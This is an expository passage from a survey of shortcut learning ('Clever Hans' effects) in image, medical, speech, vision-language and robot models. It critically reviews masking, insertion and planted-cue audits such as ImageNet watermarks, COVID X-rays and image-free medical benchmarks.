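Delzer and Bender mention the horse tag alongside another popular example of a spurious correlation, a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained this classifier to be bad in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did.

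The experiment was designed to test LIME, an explanation method that itself uses masking. LIME divides a picture into patches, greys out many random combinations of them, and runs the classifier on each result. It then fits a weighted sum that approximates the classifier's output near the original picture. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation, and in this case they were patches of snow.

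The experimenters showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning. Eight were right, and the two mistakes were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students said they would trust the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

These numbers suggest that explanations can help people notice a shortcut. However, the study had no comparison group that looked at the same ten pictures again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look. The study also provides no evidence on how often classifiers learn to rely on snow when nobody arranges the training data to make them do so.

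### Watermarks in ImageNet

ImageNet is a much larger test of the same idea, with 1,000 classes, too many for a person to compare sets of eigenvalues. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) automated this step by scoring each class on how cleanly its heatmaps separate into groups. They checked the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring ones and 63 random ones by hand. A high score was a good sign that a class contained a suspicious cue, but they also found such cues in low-scoring classes. The cues included Chinese characters printed across pictures of cartons, a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

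They then ran insertion tests on a network that classified 100 of the classes, adding one cue to every validation picture in each test. The carton characters clearly reduced accuracy, and a pattern of puzzle pieces from the "jigsaw puzzle" class made it collapse. It's debatable whether that pattern is a spurious cue, since it's often the only thing that makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle. The garbage truck watermark had very little effect, even though it had stood out in the heatmaps.

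Anders and colleagues found the garbage truck result somewhat surprising. The heatmaps may have been misleading, or the watermark may make "garbage truck" more likely, but not by enough to outweigh a clear view of something else. Accuracy across 100 classes can't distinguish between these explanations. Removing the watermark from the garbage trucks that have it would be a better test.

#### The carton watermark

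Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, measured the carton cue on a larger scale. Many carton pictures in ImageNet's training set have Chinese text across the middle, usually the name of a carton factory or a contact person, but none in the validation set do. More often, the test data share the cue, which hides the shortcut. Here the missing cue may have hurt the standard network, ResNet-50, which recognised only 48% of cartons compared with 76% of all pictures.

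The researchers added a transparent watermark to every validation picture, consisting of the Chinese word for "shortcut" repeated three times. It affected the models' predictions even though its wording differed from that of the training watermarks. They tested 19 models, including several trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. The table shows the accuracy of a selection of these models, in per cent.

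| Model | Accuracy, no watermark | Accuracy, watermark added | Change in accuracy on cartons (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 76.1 | 49.4 | +40 |
| ResNet-50, trained on pictures in altered styles | 60.1 | 42.8 | +52 |
| ResNet-50, random squares hidden in training | 77.0 | 59.0 | +32 |
| MAE, pre-trained by filling in hidden patches | 86.9 | 83.4 | +30 |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with captions | 76.5 | 72.1 | +12 |
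| Average of all 19 models | 78.6 | 67.9 | +26.7 |

The last column is better evidence of a shortcut than the overall drop, although the drop is more dramatic. Text across the middle of a picture could make any object harder to recognise, even if the model doesn't associate text with cartons. But it shouldn't make cartons easier to recognise, and accuracy on cartons rose in every model.

The two measures can also differ widely. MAE lost only 3.5 points overall but gained 30 points on cartons. CLIP lost 4.4 points overall, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by just 0.01 percentage points, so wrong "carton" answers can hardly explain its loss. The carton figures are also based on only 50 validation pictures, so CLIP's 12-point gain on cartons is a difference of six pictures.

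CLIP had no special training on ImageNet. It classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a huge collection of web pictures used to train some versions of CLIP, and suggest that the association came from these pictures. If so, collecting more web pictures doesn't remove the cue, because it is already common on the web.

#### Other classes and other scripts

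Other classes besides cartons are affected. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) inserted strings of seven random characters at random positions in 998 ImageNet pictures. They made separate sets for Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and for digits, and ran 20 standard models on them. For each class, they measured how reliably a model's score for that class separated watermarked pictures from plain ones.

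The different scripts work as controls for one another. Latin characters, Hindi characters and digits had the largest effect on classes like "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. Chinese characters had a much stronger effect, and the classes affected included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no obvious connection with text. The damage that any overlay does to a picture can't easily explain this difference. Chinese characters also made some classes less likely.

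In one network, GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the Chinese watermarks. The measure detects consistent shifts in a score, which can be too small to change the top answer, so sensitivity doesn't necessarily lead to wrong answers.

### Models trained without labels

In all the cases so far except CLIP, human labels connected the cue to a class. Many current models first learn general features from unlabelled pictures, and developers add a small classifier afterwards. Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* that these models often have the same problem.

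One of Kauffmann and colleagues' cases was anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal pictures look like and flags those that differ. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) recounts that explanations revealed such a model's sensitivity to antialiasing, the smoothing that software can apply when it resizes a picture. Like the aeroplane borders, this cue came from image processing. It is also spread over the whole picture in fine detail, so no square mask could cover it without covering everything else. Kauffmann and colleagues found it by expressing the explanation in terms of coarse and fine patterns instead of locations.

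The carton tests also included a ResNet-50 that learned its features from ImageNet without labels, using a method called MoCo v3. Only its last layer was trained with labels. Adding the watermark lowered its accuracy from 74.6% to 53.9% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 44 points, slightly more than in the ordinary ResNet-50. The unlabelled training had evidently produced features that respond to the watermark, and training one layer with labels was enough to connect them to cartons.

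Some cues affect only some of these models. *SwordBench* (2026) put transparent words over ImageNet pictures, choosing words that caused large drops in accuracy. The same words caused no drop in DINOv2, a model that learns from pictures alone. The suggested reason is that CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, learn from pictures paired with text and so come to use written words as hints, whereas DINOv2's training doesn't encourage this. This seems plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. The result covers only misleading words, so it doesn't rule out that DINOv2 relies on the kind of cue that MoCo v3 picked up.

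### Removing a watermark cue

If a model relies on a shortcut, removing its access to the cue should make it more robust, so trying to repair the model also tests for the shortcut. Anders and colleagues, for example, made the cue uninformative by continuing to train their network with the carton characters added to pictures of all classes. Its accuracy on watermarked pictures clearly improved, and its accuracy on ordinary ones did not visibly fall.

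Another approach is to discard the features that respond to the cue. Bykov and colleagues reused an ImageNet network's features for a different set of 256 classes and ranked the features by their sensitivity to Chinese watermarks. Removing the most sensitive 0.5% greatly reduced the new classifier's response to the watermarks, and removing up to 10% had no significant effect on its accuracy. Sensitivity to watermarks can therefore carry over to a new task that doesn't need it.

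Schnake and colleagues instead clean the training pictures and train a new model. Their method represents each picture as a sum of simple strokes and subtracts the strokes that make up the watermark. In a trial with watermarks they had added to handwritten digits, the new models came within 0.7 percentage points of models trained on clean pictures. Blanking out the watermark's pixels worked less well, partly because it left grey shapes with sharp edges, which a new model can learn in place of the watermark. The trial relied on a mask showing exactly where the watermark was, so it did not test whether an unknown cue could be found.

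Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, try to do without that knowledge. An image generator makes a small change to a picture that changes the classifier's answer, and a person or another model compares the two versions. If a classifier for smiling changes its answer because a copyright tag appeared while the face stayed the same, the reviewer rejects the new answer. The altered picture is added to the training data with its original label, and the classifier is retrained. In effect, the generator supplies the removal and insertion tests, so the reviewer only has to judge whether the person is smiling.

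Delzer and Bender found this method the most consistently effective of those they compared, but they also helped develop it, so independent support for it is limited.

Repairing one shortcut can make another worse. Training on pictures in altered styles is meant to stop a network from relying on texture, but a network trained this way (second row of the carton table) gained 52 points on watermarked cartons, compared with 40 for the standard one. The difference is only six pictures, but Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with other cues and other methods. More recent work therefore targets several cues together. *MiMu* (2025), for instance, trains and tests models on pictures that combine misleading backgrounds with one or two watermarks.

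### How common shortcuts are, and which ones remain hidden

We can't estimate from these cases how often classifiers rely on shortcuts, because researchers publish the shortcuts they find and nobody knows how many classes or models they checked without finding one. The hand-checked ImageNet classes don't provide a rate either. Anders and colleagues judged by eye whether a class contained a suspicious cue, and the garbage truck watermark shows that such a cue may have little effect on a model's answers. The tests on 19 and 20 models cover a reasonable range of models, but researchers already knew about the kind of cue they were testing.

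A rare cue is also easy to miss in an overall score. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a test that added a watermark to zebra pictures. When a quarter of the zebra pictures in the training set had the watermark, adding it to the test pictures changed accuracy by only 3.6%, compared with 50% when all the zebra pictures in the training set had it. The horse tag was on a fifth of the horse photographs, which is rare enough that a classifier's reliance on it would be hard to detect from accuracy.

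Heatmaps find some of these cues, but Bender and colleagues point out that they can miss a reliance on an object's size or position, the overall colour of a picture, or the absence of something. Grouping the heatmaps doesn't solve this, and Delzer and Bender found that it also works poorly when the cue is complex or when very few pictures break the usual pattern. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent tags, watermarks and borders, which are small, stay in one place and are easy to recognise once pointed out.

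*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) restates an earlier result that shortcuts cannot, in general, be identified from the training data alone, however good the search method. Someone has to know, for example, that the label "horse" is meant to refer to the animal and not the tag. The same problem limits the edits researchers use to test and repair models, because any set of edits covers only some of the cues in real data.

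## Audits that hide what the task requires

The removal and insertion tests on tags and watermarks depended on someone first suspecting a cue. An experimenter can run a cue-only test without suspecting a particular cue, by hiding whatever the task requires, such as the lungs in an X-ray meant for diagnosing a lung disease. If the score stays above chance, the rest of the input probably contains information about the answer, although the test doesn't identify that information.

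A good score from a model trained on masked inputs shows only that the dataset contains a usable cue. One such model is the Sonic agent that Song and colleagues trained on the scoreboard alone. To draw conclusions about a particular model, researchers have to train it on full inputs and mask only the test inputs. Several well-known audits train on masked inputs but draw conclusions that only the second method could support.

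A model can also score above chance on masked inputs without relying on spurious cues. The surroundings may contain legitimate evidence, the mask may leave some of the required evidence showing, or one answer may be more common than the others.

### Chest X-rays with the lungs covered

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with accuracies above 90%. Most took all their COVID-19 images from a single public repository and their other images from elsewhere, so a network could score well by recognising where an image came from. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could do this with the lungs hidden. They scaled each X-ray to 360 pixels on its shorter side, blacked out a central square of up to 300 × 300 pixels, and trained a network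 on the masked images to identify which of four public collections each came from.

They reported the AUC, the chance of ranking a random member of one group above a random member of another, which is 0.5 for guessing. With the largest square, the AUC was between 0.93 and 0.999 for every pair of collections. The network performed less well than these values suggest, recognising only 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images. The AUCs were high largely because it rarely mistook other images for COVID-19 ones. Every AUC stayed above 0.92 when they evened out the contrast, cropped the pictures to a similar shape and used a smaller square.

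Maguolo and Nanni then trained networks to separate COVID-19 images from others, and tested them on non-COVID images from a collection left out of training. The AUC was 0.68 and 0.62 when two of the collections were left out, and about 0.4 for the third. The third collection contains only children's X-rays, which probably differed so much from the other non-COVID images that the networks classified them as COVID-19.

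Combining the collections had clearly created a strong cue. But these networks had learned from masked pictures, so the experiment doesn't show that any published detector relied on the cue. Haynes, Johnston and Elyan (2024), in *Generalisation challenges in deep learning models for medical imagery*, provided evidence of such reliance in six networks, including versions of published detectors. They trained the networks on complete X-rays and then tested them with a black box over the lungs. As a control, they placed a box over a random region instead. The table gives the AUCs, with the last column averaged over three datasets from other sources.

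| Network | Complete X-ray | Random region covered | Lungs covered | Outside datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Deep-COVID | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| DenseNet, pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| DenseNet, pre-trained on chest X-rays | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet, pre-trained on chest X-rays and further COVID-19 images | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
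| Small four-layer network | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.55 |

Four of the six networks kept an AUC above 0.75 when the lungs were hidden. Damage from the black box can't explain these scores, because it would lower them. Haynes and colleagues infer that the DenseNet pre-trained on ImageNet relied almost exclusively on features outside the lungs. That goes a little too far, since the network may work like the "or" classifier and be able to use either the lungs or the surroundings alone.

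Sharpness is one possible cue. The non-COVID training images came from one hospital and were at most 500 pixels a side, while some COVID-19 images were 3,500.

The four networks that did well with the lungs covered did badly on outside data, as expected if they relied on a shortcut. However, six networks are too few to establish a general rule, and the two exceptions had both been pre-trained on chest X-rays, which could explain both results. One of them also did poorly on complete X-rays, so its performance could not fall much when the box covered the lungs.

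### Skin photographs with the lesion removed

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) trained networks to tell melanoma from harmless skin lesions while hiding more and more of the lesion. They used 2,594 close-up photographs from the ISIC Archive, a public collection. First they blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible. Then they hid the outline under a black rectangle. Finally they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 picture, to hide the lesion's size too. They trained and tested separate networks for each version of the masked pictures.

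A follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (Bissoto, Valle and Avila, 2020), repeated the experiment after replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training pictures. The table gives the AUCs for both experiments.

| What was hidden | Original surroundings | Averaged surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion, with its outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
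| Lesion and outline | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| About 70% of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 |

With 70% of the picture covered, the networks still scored higher than the 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had achieved in an earlier study. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the dermatologists judged a different set of 100 photographs and hadn't practised on thousands from the same archive. A completely black picture is a more useful benchmark. The networks scored 0.50 on it, so unequal numbers of benign and malignant lesions can't explain the result.

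Averaging the surroundings lowered the score from 0.711 to 0.598, so the networks had been using them. But Bissoto and colleagues acknowledge in the follow-up that the surrounding skin could provide legitimate evidence, and averaging removes any real signs of disease there along with photographic artifacts. To separate the two, the researchers marked seven possible spurious cues in the photographs by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches. None had more than a modest correlation with the diagnosis. The networks may be combining many weak cues or, as Bissoto and colleagues think more likely, using a subtle difference between cameras or procedures that people can't see.

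Testing on a different collection doesn't show whether the cues are spurious either. Networks trained on the most heavily masked ISIC pictures scored 0.715 on similarly masked pictures from a teaching atlas, about the same as on ISIC itself. This might mean that healthy-looking skin near a melanoma really differs from other skin, but Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the two collections share the same biases.

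In the version with averaged surroundings and the largest rectangle, almost nothing about the patient remained except the rectangle's size and position. These depended on the lesion, and an AUC of 0.598 suggests that they carried some information. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, objected that the rectangular masks hide a lesion's shape, which is crucial to diagnosis, and switched to masks that preserve it. Those masks are less suitable for this kind of audit because they leave a real symptom visible.

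### Brain outlines and silent recordings

It can take medical knowledge to tell whether a score that survives masking reflects a shortcut. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studied brain scans of 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. Researchers commonly prepare such scans by skull-stripping, which uses software to delete everything outside the brain. The study also used versions of the scans in which each point was made black or white depending on whether its brightness passed a threshold, which removed the texture of the brain tissue and left only shapes.

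Networks trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans were right 81.6% of the time. Networks trained on black-and-white versions reached 78.1%, 79.6% and 81.6%, depending on the threshold. The lowest threshold left little more than a silhouette of the brain. Without skull-stripping, networks trained on ordinary scans reached 71.1%. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely on the contour that skull-stripping creates as a shortcut.

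The experiment shows that texture is unnecessary for this level of accuracy. The word "shortcut" is harder to justify, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and doctors already use brain volume as a marker. A network that measures shrinkage from the outline could be using a medically sensible cue. Tinauer and colleagues also trained separate networks on each version of the scans, so the scores don't show what the networks trained on ordinary scans relied on. To investigate that, they compared heatmaps, which highlighted similar areas in the ordinary and black-and-white versions. A direct test would be to run the networks trained on ordinary scans on the black-and-white ones.

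Silence in a speech recording is less plausible as medical evidence. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) reported almost perfect accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus, a collection used in dementia research. This result prompted Jouaiti and Ma's September 2026 audit, which trained classifiers on near-silence from five other collections.

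The audit also tested how much classifiers could learn from the first second of each recording, which contained no speech in about 85% of the dysarthria and depression recordings. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers on that second alone and tested them on complete recordings. These classifiers scored 0.73 for dysarthria and 0.75 for depression, compared with 0.82 and 0.75 for classifiers trained on complete recordings. Whatever they learned from the first second must therefore also be present in the complete recordings, where an ordinary classifier could learn it.

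For dysarthria, the classifiers seemed to rely mostly on loudness, which can depend on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. But after Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness, a classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92, so loudness can't be the only cue.

Results from the smaller collections need more caution. In a Parkinson's collection with 37 speakers, the score on silence ranged from 0.46 to 0.87, depending on how the researchers encoded the sound and whether they filtered out noise. The test set had only about seven speakers, so much of this variation could be chance.

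### Overinterpretation

The mask can also follow the model's own responses instead of anatomy. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the smallest set of pixels that keeps a classifier confident. Let x_S be a picture in which only the pixels in S are visible and the others have the average colour. The set S is sufficient for class c if

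f_c(x_S) ≥ τ,

where f_c is the probability the model gives to that class and τ is a threshold such as 0.99. To find a small S, the researchers mask each visible pixel in turn, permanently remove the one whose loss reduces the probability least, and repeat. For a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, going through all of them takes about 525,000 runs of the model. For larger pictures, Carter and colleagues used gradients to remove many pixels at a time.

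A model overinterprets when it treats pixels that mean nothing to a person as strong evidence for a class. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fewer than 5% of an image's pixels were enough on average for 99% confidence. Four people shown only 5% of each picture's pixels classified 19.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with roughly 94% for people shown complete pictures.

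The study includes both designs that other auditors tend to confuse. These results are for one type of network, and two other types gave similar results.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete pictures | Complete pictures | 95.2% |
| Complete pictures | 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 94.8% |
| Complete pictures | 5% of pixels, random | 10.1% |
| 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 5% of pixels, chosen by the search | 95.0% |
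| 5% of pixels, random | 5% of pixels, random | 51.3% |

The second row shows that the chosen pixels are sufficient for a network trained on complete pictures. The random pixels in the third row gave chance accuracy, so a mostly blank picture doesn't produce right answers by itself. However, the search selects pixels that preserve the network's answer, and some of them may play little part when the whole picture is visible. A second network of the same design, trained from a different starting point, classified only 25.8% of the first network's reduced pictures correctly, so the chosen pixels are at least partly specific to one network.

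In the fourth row, new networks could learn from the chosen pixels. Carter and colleagues conclude that these pixels also contain a general cue, and they found that pixels chosen for one type of network could be used to train another. But the search depended on the first network's answer, so the pattern of visible pixels may have revealed that answer to the new networks. The random pixels in the last row avoid this problem, so their 51.3% is safer, though much less dramatic, evidence that a small fraction of a CIFAR-10 picture contains useful information.

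The results for ImageNet photographs look more like reliance on ordinary spurious cues. A standard network needed on average 9% of the picture to reach 90% confidence, and the chosen pixels tended to lie near the borders. For a pizza they were mostly on the plate and table, and for a giant panda they included bamboo. Such context can be legitimate evidence, since bamboo does make a panda more likely, but a model that needs nothing else will make mistakes when the context changes. In CIFAR-10, the sufficient sets were smaller for pictures that the networks misclassified than for those they got right. This suggests that small sufficient sets are connected with real errors, but doesn't prove that they caused them.

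### Benchmarks answered without the picture

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question. The question can contain clues, so auditors ask it without the picture. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models this way on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals. Without the pictures, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Many of the questions describe the patient's symptoms, and diagnosing from a description is a legitimate skill.

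To rule out this explanation, Gu and colleagues selected 175 questions that clinicians agreed were unanswerable without the picture, such as those that ask only for the diagnosis. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the pictures and 37.7% without them. GPT-4o, an older model, scored 3.4% without them because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the right response.

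Further tests suggested that GPT-5 was getting answers from the list of options. Without the pictures, its score fell to 32.0% when the researchers reordered the options, and to 20.0% when they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With the pictures, the same replacement raised the score to 90.9%, because the wrong options had become easy to rule out. GPT-5 may have memorised some of the original questions, which are available online, or learned which diagnoses tend to appear together and which of them is usually correct.

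None of this shows that the models ignore pictures when they have them. In another test, Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions with ones that matched a different option. GPT-5 was right 83.3% of the time with the original pictures and 51.7% with the replacements. The researchers present the drop as a sign of brittleness, but a model that ignored the pictures would hardly ever have switched to the new correct answer. *Mirage Probes* (2026) notes that an answer alone doesn't reveal whether a model used the picture, so success without the picture is only an indirect sign.

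#### Larger audits in 2026

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks. Without pictures or videos, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. They also tended to describe pictures they had not been given. On a separate set of 200 questions, the models tested did this more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt.

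The percentage of accuracy retained is easy to misread because it includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with the images and 43.8% without them (456 of 1,042 questions), so it retained 71% of its accuracy. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the retained share to 57%. The correction would be much larger for yes-or-no questions.

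Asadi and colleagues also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. They suggest that a model answering as if it had the image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing. The model may also answer more cautiously when asked to guess. Either way, auditors who ask for guesses may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

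Asadi and colleagues trained a small model that can't process images on the public questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. The model then outscored all the leading vision-language models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This shows that the benchmark's text contains a powerful cue, but not that the larger models use it, because they hadn't been trained in this way.

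One remedy is to delete every question that any of the tested models answers correctly without the image. For three benchmarks and three models, this left only about a quarter of the questions. Some of the deleted questions were probably sound, because if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions even if the text contained no clue. The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because a tested model that repeated its text-only answers would get all of them wrong. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, which is below chance, even though it now had the images. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the reduced benchmarks only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

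*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), from October 2026, gives a mathematical reason why models might learn to neglect pictures. Let Q be the question, V the picture and A the answer. The information that the picture adds is

β = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a dataset asks for the colour of a banana, and the answer is "yellow" 90% of the time and "green" otherwise. The uncertainty before seeing the picture is about 0.47 bits, and a clear picture reduces it to 0, so β is 0.47 bits. If the colours were equally common, β would be 1 bit.

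The paper proves that β is also the difference in average training loss, the quantity that training minimises, between the best possible model without pictures and the best possible model with them. If β is small, a model that ignores pictures is almost optimal, and training does little to correct it. Across ten subject areas, at least one of five models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the picture. Having the picture improved accuracy by anywhere from 1.2 percentage points in one area to 77.3 in another, so an average over many areas can be misleading.

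### Robots with a blank camera or instruction

Vision-language-action models control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a particular grocery item. With all the cameras blacked out, three models' success rates fell to almost zero. When only the camera that views the whole scene was blacked out, leaving the one on the robot's wrist, the same models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. They evidently needed to see, but the wrist camera's view was enough for many tasks.

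Fei and colleagues then left the instruction blank. A model called OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking out an object, and much worse only on long tasks with several steps. They concluded that OpenVLA-OFT behaves more like a model without language.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) gives an innocent explanation for why a model might ignore instructions on LIBERO tasks. In one group of tasks, the goal is always the same and only the starting positions differ, so the instruction adds nothing. In the object group, each target comes with its own set of other objects, so the scene reveals which task it is. Only the "goal" group has ten different goals for the same scene, so the model needs the instruction there. Ignoring the instruction isn't a failure in the first two groups, but it would be in a kitchen where the robot has to do what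 it is told.

Results for another model, π₀, support this explanation. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". π₀ succeeded in 43.4% of the object tasks but only 2.2% of the goal tasks. Its average success rate over all four task groups was 26%, compared with 94% in Fei and colleagues' tests with normal instructions, so its performance depends at least partly on language.

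However, with the paper's own steering method added, π₀ succeeded in 96.2% of the object tasks under the same empty command, but still in only 5.4% of the goal tasks. The scene therefore contained enough information to identify the object tasks, and the earlier drop in those tasks apparently occurred mainly because the unfamiliar command stopped π₀ from using it.

An instruction that conflicts with the scene is therefore a better test than a blank one, because the model has both sources of information and can't follow both. Fei and colleagues changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", with both items on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original target. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports similar tests within an experiment of 21,350 attempts. OpenVLA-OFT ignored the instruction where the layout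 predicted the task.

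## Experiments with a cue planted on purpose

When an audit of a real model finds no spurious cue, researchers usually can't tell whether the model is sound or the audit missed something. To test a detection method, they therefore add a cue to the training data themselves, for example by stamping a hospital's tag on all the X-rays of one class. If the trained model relies on the tag, they can score the method on whether it detects that reliance.

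### Making sure that the model uses the cue

A model may ignore a planted cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an earlier benchmark in which the background always revealed whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. The benchmark's creators had assumed that an accurate model must be using the background, so a saliency map that highlighted the animal would have scored badly even if the model was using the animal.

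Their own benchmark scrambles the labels to limit how accurate a model can be without using the cue. In a task with two classes, they keep each picture's label with probability r, flip it otherwise, and then add the cue to every picture whose new label is positive. A model that ignores the cue can't expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r). With r = 0.5, the original picture carries no information about its new label, so a model that is right 95% of the time must be relying on the cue. The scrambling makes the task less realistic, because a real shortcut usually appears alongside genuine evidence for the label.

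Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, leave the labels alone and check the trained model with an insertion test. They take pictures that lack the cue and that the model doesn't assign to the cue's class, c. Then they add the cue and measure how often the answer changes to c:

spurious score = P[f(x with cue) = c | f(x) ≠ c],

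where f(x) now stands for the class that the model chooses. They treat a model as relying on the cue if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every planted cue. A model that uses the cue only some of the time drops out of the comparison.

A jump in the test score is a simpler sign that a classifier relies on the planted cue. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), adding coughs to all the "happy" clips in a collection of emotional speech raised the AUC for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943.

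### Hint pixels in Atari games

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) planted a cue to check a saliency map they had designed for game agents. They made the map by masking parts of the picture with a small blur instead of a grey square, which would add edges and a colour that weren't in the picture. In Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels, which makes its position less certain without adding a new object.

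For the screen Iₜ at time t, the masked screen is

Φ(Iₜ, i, j) = Iₜ ⊙ (1 − M(i, j)) + A(Iₜ) ⊙ M(i, j).

A(Iₜ) is a blurred copy of the whole screen, and ⊙ multiplies two pictures pixel by pixel. M(i, j) is a grid of weights that follow a bell curve centered on the point (i, j), with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the peak weight is 1, the blurred copy has a weight of 61% at a distance of 5 pixels and 14% at 10 pixels, so the blur has no sharp edge.

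The importance of the point (i, j) is

S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, Φ(Iₜ, i, j))‖²,

where π is the list of scores, one per action, that the agent's network computes just before turning them into probabilities. Suppose "up" and "down" have scores of 2 and 0.5, and the blur changes them to 1 and 1.5. Each score has moved by 1, so S = ½(1² + 1²) = 1. Greydanus and colleagues found that using scores gave sharper maps than using probabilities, but it has a drawback. If the blur raises both scores by 1, S is again 1, although the probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

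The screens were 80 × 80 pixels. Measuring every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 masked runs of the network per screen.

To test the maps, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy a strong "expert" agent. They added "hint pixels" at the top of each screen, one for each action, and lit up the one for the action that the expert considered best, so an agent could copy the expert without looking at the game. Control agents got hint pixels with random values, so they had to watch the game. After 3 million frames of training, all the agents scored at least as well as the human baseline. The researchers couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games.

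The control agents make this evidence much stronger. Both groups had hint pixels in the same place, so a map that only marked conspicuous pixels would have looked the same for both. The gradient-based maps that Clark and colleagues tested failed a similar comparison, because they marked a watermark about equally whether or not it had been informative in training.

Still, Greydanus and colleagues judged the difference by eye and gave no figures for it. They also did not report how the agents scored when the hints were wrong, which would have shown how much the agents depended on the hints. In some frames, the maps of the hint-reading agents marked the ball too.

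#### The student survey

Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of a control agent and a hint-reading agent playing Breakout, first without the maps and then with them. The share who thought the control agent had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% to 58.1%, while the share who chose the hint-reading agent fell from 48.4% to 25.8%. Both times, 16.1% couldn't tell. The hint-reading agent's main source of information was the ball according to 67.7% of students before they saw the maps, and the hint pixels according to the same percentage afterward.

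The rise from 35.5% to 58.1% amounts to only seven more students out of 31, and 13 still didn't choose the control agent. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice. The questions were also multiple choice, so the hint pixels may have been among the listed answers, which would have made them easier to name.

#### An agent without a planted cue

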